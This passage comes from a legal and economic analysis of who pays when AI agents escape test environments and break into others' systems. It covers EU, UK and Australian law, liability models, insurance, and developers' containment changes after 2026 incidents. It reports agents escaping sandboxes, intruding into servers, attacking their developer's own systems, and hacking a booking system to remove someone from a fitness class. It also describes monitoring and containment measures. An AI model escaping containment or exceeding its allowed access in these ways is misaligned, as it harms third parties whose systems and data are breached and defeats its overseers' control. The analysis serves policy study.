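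Most of the organisations hit in 2026 could not use a law like this, because Article 5 gives the right to compensation only to natural persons, not companies or governments. Article 6 limits the claim to death or injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data "not used for professional purposes". Under the European Union's recitals, even partly professional use rules out a claim for data, whereas physical property is excluded only if it is used exclusively for work. If an agent ruined a laptop that a freelance designer used for both work and family photos, the designer could claim for the laptop and the photos but not for a client's drawings.

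Copying data does not count as corrupting it, because the recitals distinguish corruption from leaks. Pure economic loss and breaches of privacy do not create liability by themselves.

A developer whose agent escaped from an internal test may also have a defense. Under Article 11, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the EU market nor put it into service, which means using it commercially in the EU for the first time. A company that develops a product for its own use counts as a manufacturer, so a developer that tested its agent in Paris might be liable. A test on American machines seems to fall outside the directive. A victim could argue that the agent was first used in the EU when it broke into a European server, but that is a strained reading of a rule about commercial use.

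Axios expects the directive to help people harmed by "defective commercial AI software", but only certain kinds of loss qualify. Axios describes an Australian who asked an agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. The table includes a European version of that case, on the assumption that the directive already applies.

| Victim | Can the victim claim? | Does the loss count? | Was the agent on the EU market or in service there? |
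|---|---|---|---|
| A German company whose files an agent corrupts during an American test | No | No, because it uses the data for work | Probably not |
| The private owner of a hobby wiki whose pages an agent overwrites during the same test | Yes | Yes, unless the owner can restore them at no cost | Probably not |
| Someone whose family photos a commercial agent deletes while working for a stranger | Yes | Yes, unless a free backup exists | Yes |
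| Someone whom a commercial agent removes from a fitness class | Yes | No | Yes |

Harmed companies might have gained more from the AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022. Claimants would still have had to prove fault under national law, but in some cases courts would have presumed that the fault caused what the AI did. Courts could also have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The loss to victims of escaped agents may be modest, since an unreleased research model might not have counted as high-risk.

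### Claims under data protection law

Article 82 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) may help people whose records an agent copied. It entitles anyone who suffers damage, including distress, from a breach of the Regulation to compensation from the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that the damage need not be serious. Later that year, in a case about a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency, it held that a well-founded fear of misuse can count as damage. Germany's Federal Court of Justice went further in 2024, in a case about data that outsiders had collected from Facebook. It treated the loss of control over personal data as damage in itself and suggested that €100 might be appropriate. At that rate, the 2,000 people in the software registry example would receive €200,000 in total.

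It is unclear whether OpenAI would be the controller, under the GDPR, of records that its agents copied without its knowledge. OpenAI would argue that it never decided to process the records, and claimants would respond that it chose to run the agents that copied them. The GDPR applies to a company's processing outside the EU mainly if the company is serving people in the EU or monitoring their behaviour, and a hacking test doesn't obviously do either.

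The hacked organisation is easier to sue, because it is usually the controller of the records it holds. It can avoid liability only by proving that it was not in any way responsible for the damage, and under the Bulgarian case, controllers must prove that their security was adequate. A European registry could therefore have to compensate its users' employees for a break-in by OpenAI's agent, and would then have to recover the money from OpenAI under national law.

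### The United Kingdom

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access a crime but, unlike the CFAA, gives victims no right to sue. English courts find such a right in a criminal statute only if Parliament meant to create one, and this Act deals only with offences and their punishment. A criminal court can order a hacker to compensate the victim, but only after a conviction.

A conviction over an escaped agent is unlikely. Under section 1 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended to secure access and knew it was unauthorised. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) concludes that this intent appears to have been absent in July. Section 3 covers recklessness about impairing a computer, but the defendant must still know that the act is unauthorised. Krook's *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) explains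 that an AI can't be guilty either, because it has neither legal personality nor a guilty mind in UK law, so there may be nobody to hold responsible for a crime.

Mishcon de Reya asks whether the law should punish anyone who, through negligence or recklessness, releases an AI system that can do actual damage to other people's computers. A recklessness offence could apply to a developer that knew its agents had escaped before and ran another test anyway. A negligence offence would also cover a developer that should have known. British workplace safety law is a possible model. An employer can commit an offence by exposing outsiders to a health or safety risk, even if nobody gets hurt, unless it took all reasonably practicable precautions. Krook proposes strict liability offences for developers, mainly to address agents that hire people to commit crimes. Parliament has not adopted any of these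 ideas. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, has been reviewing product liability, but the existing statute covers only injury and damage to private property.

For now, a hacked company's main civil claim is negligence, which limits recovery for purely economic loss much as California law does. It could also try a claim for trespass to goods if the agent interfered with its machines. The narrow English rule in *Rylands* is unlikely to help.

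Individuals can bring claims under the UK's version of the GDPR and might also sue for misuse of private information. In *Warren v DSG Retail* (2021), hackers took a customer's details from an electronics retailer. The judge rejected his claims for misuse of private information and breach of confidence because the retailer had not itself misused the data. A developer whose own agent took the data is in a weaker position than that retailer, though it would still argue that it never meant to take anything.

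Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) suggests borrowing from British law on self-driving cars. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and then seeks the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. Interface would also move liability from users to developers as agents become more autonomous. This shift would make no difference for an internal test, in which the developer is also the user, but victims would still benefit from having an insurer pay first.

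### Australia

Australia no longer has a separate strict liability rule for dangerous things that escape. In *Burnie Port Authority v General Jones* (1994), a contractor's welding started a fire that destroyed frozen vegetables a company had stored in the port authority's building in Tasmania. The High Court held, five to two, that negligence law had absorbed the rule in *Rylands*. *Strict Liability Restricted*, a critical commentary on the decision, reports the majority's view that courts could no longer apply the old rule precisely. The case summary *Burnie Port Authority v General Jones Property Ltd; HCA 1994* adds that the judges expected most people who could win under *Rylands* to win in negligence too.

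General Jones won in negligence. The court held that the port authority had a non-delegable duty, which the legal journal Hearsay explains as a duty to ensure that reasonable care is taken. The authority therefore had to pay for its contractor's carelessness. The judges said that the law requires more care for more dangerous activities, and that this sometimes amounts "practically to a guarantee of safety".

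*Burnie* could help a victim if an outside firm ran the test. If the decision applied to the test that the security firm Irregular misconfigured, OpenAI would be liable for Irregular's carelessness even if OpenAI had chosen the firm sensibly. But the duty in *Burnie* rested on control of premises, and a court would have to extend it to control of a computer network. The decision would not help anyone harmed by an escape from a test that everyone involved had run carefully.

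Australian law can be more generous than California's about financial loss. In *Perre v Apand* (1999), a company supplied diseased seed potatoes to one farm, and neighbouring growers lost their right to sell in Western Australia. The High Court allowed them to recover their losses although their crops were healthy. The ruling depended partly on the growers being few and identifiable, and the organisations whose servers an agent enters are also few and identifiable.

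Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access* mentions another possible claim for individuals, serious invasion of privacy, a tort that Parliament created in 2024. The invasion must be intentional or reckless, so a developer that consciously took an unjustifiable risk of a break-in could be liable even if it didn't know about the particular one. The tort would probably not help anyone over the Medicare incident, because Prime Minister Anthony Albanese has said there is a "clear indication" that the agent obtained no personal details.

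Criminal charges over that incident also look unlikely. In September Albanese said a review would consider whether OpenAI could be charged, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes that by November the Guardian was reporting that OpenAI would not face criminal penalties. Albanese gave no direct answer when asked whether this was because the company had not technically broken the law, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

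The Australian government has accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. One is to consider a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if an AI model it developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone knew about the intrusion. The government also plans to create a safety regulator that could impose large penalties, with legislation due in 2027. California's statute on foreign judgments would not help Australia collect those penalties, so the regulator might have to rely on OpenAI's assets in Australia or the company's wish to keep doing business there.

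Bot Mutiny lists six obligations that the Australian government is considering for AI companies, and compensating victims is not among them. Rapid notification of incidents would help victims most, but companies would report to the government, which might not pass the information on. OpenAI learned of the June intrusion in August and told Australia in mid-September. The review also suggested protecting developers that report incidents, in line with existing limits on how Australian authorities may use such reports. If those protections also kept the reports out of civil cases, victims would need other evidence.

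## How each rule changes developers' reasons to contain agents

In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) expects the Trump administration's reliance on liability to cause conflict over who pays. Liability can make AI safer only if the prospect of paying changes what a developer does before an agent escapes. A rule that compensates victims well may not change the developer's behavior, and an injunction might change it even though victims receive no money.

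Economists often start from the model in Shavell (1980), *Strict Liability versus Negligence*. It compares the two rules only by the reasons they give people to reduce accident losses. Shavell assumed that everyone cares only about average gains and losses, that the legal system costs nothing to run, and that it doesn't matter who bears a loss. These assumptions don't fit escaped agents, but the model is a useful starting point.

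### The remaining risk and the number of tests

In the Hand test example, isolating the test machines costs $0.6 million and cuts the chance of a $50 million loss from 4% to 1%. Suppose that courts can observe all this, victims always collect, and the developer can always pay. Both rules then give the developer enough reason to isolate the machines. Isolation cuts its expected payments from $2.0 million to nothing under negligence, because a careful developer owes nothing, and to $0.5 million under strict liability. Both savings exceed the $0.6 million cost of isolation.

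A developer may run a test under negligence that it would cancel under strict liability. Suppose the test is worth $0.9 million to the developer. Under negligence, it pays $0.6 million for isolation and runs the test for a gain of $0.3 million. Outsiders still face a 1% chance of a $50 million loss, an expected loss of $0.5 million, so the test does more harm than good. Under strict liability, the developer would have to cover that loss too, which would raise its expected cost to $1.1 million, and it would cancel the test.

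Ramakrishnan answers that a jury can find the decision to run a test careless. That would solve the problem here only if the jury could tell that the test was worth $0.9 million to the developer and not $1.2 million. Under strict liability, the developer makes that calculation itself, and it knows what the test is worth.

Strict liability can also stop too many tests. Suppose the results would also help other companies fix flaws, and those fixes would be worth $0.4 million to them. The test would then be worth $1.3 million in total and should go ahead. But the developer would receive only $0.9 million of that, so it would still cancel unless someone paid it for the other companies' benefit.

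### Precautions that a court cannot observe

Suppose the developer could also have an experienced engineer read the agents' messages closely during the test. This costs $0.2 million and cuts the remaining chance of an escape from 1% to 0.4%. The reduction prevents 0.6% of $50 million, or $0.3 million, in expected losses. A court can see from the records that someone opened the messages, but not how closely they read them.

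Under negligence, the developer counts as careful once it has isolated the machines, so spending the extra $0.2 million saves it nothing. Under strict liability, that spending saves it $0.3 million and is worthwhile. This is a good argument for strict liability wherever containment depends on attention and judgement. OpenAI's on-call staff needed that kind of judgement in late June, when they advised that the run could continue.

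The difference may be smaller in practice than in the model, since that advice eventually became public. If courts also let juries infer carelessness from the escape itself, as Ramakrishnan proposes, a developer that had skimmed the messages could no longer be sure of winning, so developers would have a reason to read them closely under negligence too.

### Escapes that nobody pays for

Many escapes may never cost the developer anything. OpenAI took days to learn that it was responsible for the July attack, and Porcaro suggested soon afterwards that agents might already have reached more sensitive targets without anyone knowing. Some victims know what happened but can't afford to sue.

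If only one escape in three leads to payment, isolation reduces the developer's expected payments under strict liability by $1.5 million ÷ 3 = $0.5 million. Isolation costs $0.6 million, so the developer saves money by leaving the machines connected. Under negligence, a careless developer expects to pay $2.0 million ÷ 3, or about $0.67 million, and isolation removes all of it, so isolating the machines saves slightly more than it costs. If only one escape in four led to payment, the expected payment would fall to $0.5 million and isolation would no longer save the developer money.

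Tripling the damages would restore the original incentive. The developer would pay $150 million for one escape in three, an average of $50 million per escape, so isolation would again save it $1.5 million under strict liability. Federal antitrust law already triples damages for private claimants, partly because secret cartels are hard to catch. No similar rule applies to escaped agents, and a legislature would have to guess the right multiplier. If victims collected for half of all escapes, triple damages would overcharge developers by 50%.

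Limits on recoverable losses weaken developers' reasons to contain agents, just as missing claims do. If courts treated $40 million of the $50 million as purely economic loss and refused to compensate it, isolation would save the developer only 3% of the remaining $10 million, or $0.3 million, under strict liability. Much of the loss in July was probably purely economic, so the threat of ordinary damages probably gave OpenAI little reason to prevent it.

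### Losses larger than the developer's assets

A company can't lose more than it owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses what happens when a party's assets are smaller than the harm it might cause. If a start-up worth $10 million runs the test, isolation saves it 3% of $10 million under strict liability, or $0.3 million, so it does not isolate. Losses above $10 million don't affect its decision, so another $50 billion of losses wouldn't change it.

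Negligence is a little more robust because isolation removes all of the developer's liability. Isolation pays for itself once a developer has $20 million in assets under strict liability (3% × $20 million = $0.6 million), but only $15 million under negligence (4% × $15 million = $0.6 million). *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a later article, argues that strict liability can produce more care when precautions cost money, as they do here. Victims can't collect money already spent on isolation, so the precaution costs slightly less for a company facing bankruptcy. In this example, that lowers the strict liability threshold only from $20 million to $19.8 million.

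Ramakrishnan uses this difference to argue against strict liability for catastrophic harm. In one of his examples, a developer worth $5 billion might cause $200 billion of damage. A basic safety system costs $10 million and cuts the risk from 2% to 1%, an advanced one costs $50 million and cuts it to 0.5%, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and cuts it to 0.1%. Under strict liability the developer would choose the basic system, because the advanced one costs $40 million more but lowers the developer's expected payments by only $25 million (0.5% of $5 billion).

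He thinks negligence gives the developer a significant reason to buy the better systems. His figures support this for the advanced system but not for the comprehensive one. If courts require the advanced system, the developer can spend an extra $40 million to avoid an expected $50 million in damages. The comprehensive system would prevent another $800 million of expected harm, but it costs $200 million. With no safety system at all, the developer expects to pay only 2% of $5 billion, or $100 million, so it wouldn't buy the comprehensive system even if courts required it.

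Ramakrishnan also warns that a huge claim can make a developer more reckless while the case is pending. If the developer expects a loss in court to bankrupt it, it may as well take a dangerous gamble that could earn enough to save it. That gamble could be building more powerful models faster.

Like the case for compulsory insurance, these problems matter mainly for small developers and very large disasters.

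### Punitive damages for uninsurable risks

Weil proposes punitive damages for near misses, which would make a developer pay for the risk of a catastrophe while it still has money. Weil and colleagues also recommend expanding punitive damages to cover uninsurable risks.

Suppose each test carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $100 billion disaster, an expected loss of $10 million. A developer worth $10 billion could pay only a tenth of the damages, so it takes account of only $1 million of that expected loss. If each test also has a 1% chance of an ordinary $50 million escape, courts could make the developer account for the other $9 million by adding $900 million in punitive damages to each ordinary case, since 1% of $900 million is $9 million.

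The right addition depends heavily on the chance of disaster, which nobody knows. If the real chance were one in a million, the addition should be $9 million. The charge also works only if the same precautions prevent both ordinary escapes and disasters. Otherwise, a developer might respond by blocking agents from small websites while doing nothing about the rarer failure that could shut down a power grid.

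The US Constitution is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that punitive damages more than nine times the compensatory award would rarely be constitutional. In this example they would be 18 times the award. The Court also held in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) that jurors may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harming people outside the lawsuit, and most of the potential victims of an AI catastrophe would be outside it. A legislature couldn't simply override these limits, but it could create a civil fine for near misses. That would avoid some of the difficulty, though an agency would then have to estimate the same unknown risk.

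Weil and colleagues suggest that insurers might base premiums on near misses, so a dangerous developer would pay more long before a case reached court. California's ban on insuring punitive damages would hinder this.

### Hacking statutes, injunctions and fines

The hacking statutes give a developer little reason to isolate its machines in advance, because it probably owes nothing under them if nobody at the company knows about a break-in, however careless the company was. Once staff learn that an agent is inside someone else's systems, the statutes give the developer a strong reason to stop the test, because any further access may count as knowing. But a manager worried about these statutes might also prefer not to find out, short of wilful blindness. If courts accepted that an agent's own knowledge is enough to make the developer liable, the statutes would work much more like strict liability.

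An injunction can directly require a developer to isolate its agents. Whether isolation would save the developer money then hardly matters, because ignoring the order could bring repeated penalties for contempt. The injunction works even if victims rarely sue and the possible damage exceeds the developer's assets. But a judge can order only precautions that someone has identified and can check, so an injunction would do little to make an engineer read the agents' messages closely.

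The effect of a fine depends on its size, and California's civil penalties are too uncertain for developers to plan around. The penalties for an attack like July's could be anything from $2,500 to $44 million, depending on how the judge counts violations. Isolation lowers the chance of an escape by three percentage points, so it would save the developer $75 in expected penalties at the bottom of that range and $1.32 million at the top.

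A regulator could instead fine a developer for running the test without isolation, whether or not anything escaped. If it inspected one test in ten, the fine would have to exceed $6 million to make isolation the cheaper choice. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares such rules with liability on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether injurers can pay, whether they might escape being sued, and what each system costs to run. For escaped agents, the risk that developers won't be sued or can't pay is a reason to prefer regulation, but liability has the advantage that OpenAI understands its test environment better than any inspector does.

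Lawsuits may also deter developers by damaging their reputations. Ramakrishnan cites a book reporting that, in several studies, this kind of damage deterred companies more than the money they paid. If the same is true of AI developers, even a suit that seeks no damages could encourage better containment. Negligence cases may encourage it more than strict liability cases, because they reveal more about what the company did wrong.

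### Insurance and moral hazard

Insurance can weaken a developer's reasons to be careful, since the insurer pays for the accident. Economists call this moral hazard. An insurer can counteract it by charging careful developers less.

Under strict liability, a law could also require the $10 million start-up to buy $50 million of cover. If the insurer can check whether the machines are isolated, it might charge $2.0 million for a connected test and $0.5 million for an isolated one, leaving aside its own costs and profit. The start-up then isolates the machines because doing so saves it $1.5 million. If the insurer can't check, it charges the same premium either way, so isolation saves nothing. The start-up then has less reason to isolate than it would without insurance, when its own $10 million would be at stake.

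*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) reaches the same conclusion in general terms: compulsory insurance tends to improve care if insurers can observe it and to weaken care if they can't. The paper also finds that financial requirements can keep some companies with few assets out of activities that would have been worthwhile.

Insurers may not be willing to do this checking. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, worries mainly that companies will adopt AI more slowly without insurance. Insurers' retreat would also leave developers without an outside party that loses money when their containment fails.

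The table applies the same test to each rule. Except where noted, it assumes that victims always collect and the developer can pay.

| Rule | What isolation saves (cost $0.6 million) | What close reading saves (cost $0.2 million) | What an isolated test still costs in expected liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $2.0 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| Strict liability | $1.5 million | $0.3 million | $0.5 million |
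| Strict liability, one escape in three paid for | $0.5 million | $0.1 million | About $0.17 million |
| Strict liability, developer worth $10 million | $0.3 million | $0.06 million | $0.1 million |
| Hacking statutes | Nothing if nobody at the company knows of the break-in | Nothing, on the same condition | Nothing, on the same condition |
| Injunction requiring isolation | Penalties for contempt | Nothing | Nothing |
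| Fine for not isolating, one test in ten inspected | A tenth of the fine | Nothing | Nothing |
| Strict liability with risk-priced insurance | $1.5 million | $0.3 million if the insurer can observe it; otherwise nothing | $0.5 million, through the premium |
| Strict liability with flat-priced insurance | Nothing | Nothing | The same premium as a careless developer |

### Insured fuel tanks in Michigan

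No study appears to have examined how liability affects AI developers' containment of agents, so the best evidence comes from other hazardous industries. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared two ways of insuring underground fuel tanks, most of them at petrol stations.

In the late 1980s the federal government began requiring tank owners to show that they could pay for leaks. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana each set up a state fund. These funds typically charged about $100 a tank per year, whatever the tank's condition. By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois had run out of money. Illinois raised its fuel tax to rescue its fund, while Michigan closed its fund to new claims and made owners buy private insurance from July 1995. Private insurers charged far more for old, leak-prone tanks. One insurer charged as little as $185 a year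 for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for one of the oldest single-walled tanks.

| State | Leaks per 100 sites each year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 sites each year, 1996–2003 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (private insurance from 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 3.95 |
| Illinois (kept its state fund) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 2.42 |

Michigan's leak rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 sites than Illinois's. Across about 26,000 sites, that meant about 400 fewer leaks a year, or 3,200 over eight years. At an average clean-up cost of $125,000, this saved about $400 million.

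Michigan had more room to improve because it started with more leaks, but it also reduced them by a larger percentage. The share of petrol stations still operating fell by almost the same amount in both states, so closures don't explain Michigan's larger reduction. Yin and colleagues think it unlikely that privately insured owners hid leaks to keep their premiums down, because failing to report a leak could cost $11,000 a day and buyers normally test the soil before they purchase a site.

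The study supports compulsory insurance for AI testing if premiums reflect precautions. It also gives reason for caution about compensation funds. A levy of 0.1% of revenue, for example, would charge careful and careless developers the same rate, much as Michigan's old fund did. A legislature could reduce that problem by letting the fund recover its payments from the developer responsible.

But fuel tanks are much easier to insure than AI tests. An insurer can look up a tank's age and material, and engineers know that corrosion causes most serious leaks. A leak also leaves evidence in the soil, whereas an agent's intrusion may leave only logs that the agent or the developer can delete. And because the study compares two kinds of insurance, it can't show how much liability itself improved safety.

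### Oil drillers and hazardous work in small firms

Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied a Texas rule, passed in 2001, that made it harder for oil and gas companies to escape environmental costs through bankruptcy. Companies had to buy insurance, typically a bond, against damage they might be unable to pay for. Boomhower's *Online Appendix* covers companies that produced oil or gas between 1997 and 2006, and compares the smallest 80% with the largest 20%. The regulator set each company's licence renewal month, so companies became subject to the new requirement at different times for reasons largely unrelated to their safety records.

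According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), small drillers' violations of water protection rules fell noticeably after the change, but large drillers' did not. Many small drillers cut production, and those with the worst environmental records left the industry. Larger companies with better records took over most of the lost production.

This is what the model predicts for companies that can't pay for the harm they cause. A start-up testing a powerful open-weight AI model may be unable to pay. OpenAI and Anthropic are more like the large drillers, whose conduct hardly changed, so a similar rule might have little effect on the developers behind most of the 2026 intrusions. The Hamilton Project (2023) similarly explains that liability is a weak deterrent for natural gas producers because there are hundreds of them, mostly small and medium-sized, and bankruptcy limits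 what they pay.

Large companies may avoid liability by moving dangerous work to small ones. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied industries whose workers faced serious diseases that could take many years to appear, using a regression on the number of small firms entering the US economy between 1967 and 1980. In a later summary of the paper, they linked the growth of small corporations in risky sectors to changes in liability law in the early 1970s, and suggested that companies might be spinning off hazardous work to protect their assets.

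Their evidence is indirect, because new firms may enter a hazardous industry for ordinary commercial reasons when liability raises existing companies' costs. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* compared US states with different liability rules for pollution. After allowing for the possibility that pollution itself leads states to adopt strict liability, it found that strict liability reduced the number and severity of toxic releases. Small firms may have specialised in riskier processes without necessarily growing in number.

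More recently, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that oil and gas wells with low revenue are especially likely to pass to companies with low revenue, and that companies are less likely to plug a well after a transfer. An unplugged well can keep polluting when nobody is left to pay for it.

An AI developer could similarly try to limit its liability by hiring a thinly funded contractor to run its hacking tests. This would be harder to get away with than in the industries Ringleb and Wiggins studied. A victim may discover an intrusion within days rather than decades. The contractor also needs the developer's permission to use an unreleased model, so the victim can sue the developer for choosing the contractor carelessly. Porcaro's rule would make the tactic even less useful by letting a victim collect in full from either the host or the user of a model.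 The tactic would remain attractive for open-weight models, which anyone can run.

### Investigating and disclosing risks

Liability can also discourage a developer from looking for problems. If its staff investigate a strange alert and write down that agents can escape, their report may prove that the company knew about the danger and expose it to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan notes that this happens with toxic chemicals and other dangerous products, but thinks it matters more for AI. No regulator makes AI developers investigate the way safety agencies do in some other industries, and society depends on the developers to find out what their models might do.

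Strict liability would only partly remove developers' reasons to avoid creating evidence. The victim would no longer need to prove carelessness, so the developer would have less reason to avoid creating evidence of it. But evidence linking the developer to the harm would become more damaging, because proving that link would be nearly enough for the victim to win. A developer might therefore keep fewer logs of what its agents do outside the test environment. Under negligence, by contrast, good logs can help show that the developer was careful, and a jury can hold missing logs against it.

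Developers have a financial incentive to conceal an escape. A developer that tells its victims about a $50 million loss might have to pay all of it, while one that keeps quiet and has a one in three chance of being caught expects to pay about $17 million. Under Weil's proposal, reporting a near miss could add $900 million to what the developer owes.

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures impose extra damages on developers that fail to disclose harmful incidents or to make reasonable efforts to find them. If concealment more than tripled the damages in this example, telling the victim would be cheaper. The advantage over tripling damages for every developer is that honest developers would pay only for the harm they cause. He also proposes making directors and officers personally liable after certain catastrophes if the company had not hired independent investigators. That could influence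 people who would otherwise lose little more than their jobs if the company went bankrupt.

He still doubts that such changes would be enough, and concludes that the law must require developers to investigate risks under independent supervision before anything goes wrong. OpenAI's long public account of the July attack shows that companies sometimes disclose incidents despite the risk of liability. But Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack, and OpenAI has been less forthcoming about other escapes.

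### What developers changed after July 2026

OpenAI has made substantial changes since the attack. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* that in August the company announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. OpenAI also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI said its frontier training now runs without live internet access and its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

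A well-designed liability rule should encourage precautions like these. Removing the live connection resembles the $0.6 million isolation in the example. Using models to attack the containment may reveal weaknesses that no court would have known to ask about.

The timing doesn't show that liability caused the changes. Both pauses began before 29 September, when LASST filed the first suit over the July attack, and no victim has publicly sued for damages. OpenAI may still have acted because it expected lawsuits, but it also had other reasons. Its agents had attacked its own systems, 15 attorneys general had demanded that it preserve evidence, and members of Congress were proposing new rules. The September pause followed a specific failure that OpenAI would have wanted to fix whatever the law required.

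Anthropic's disclosures are also ambiguous. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that the company had warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question. The warning shows that Anthropic has considered the risk, but not that the risk has changed how it contains its models. In late November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay.

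Yin and colleagues could compare Michigan with Illinois because only one of the two states changed its insurance system. No similar comparison is available for the leading AI developers, because they all faced the same publicity and political pressure after July and no state had introduced strict liability for their tests. The public record doesn't show whether the cost of lawsuits influenced a particular decision, though internal documents might.
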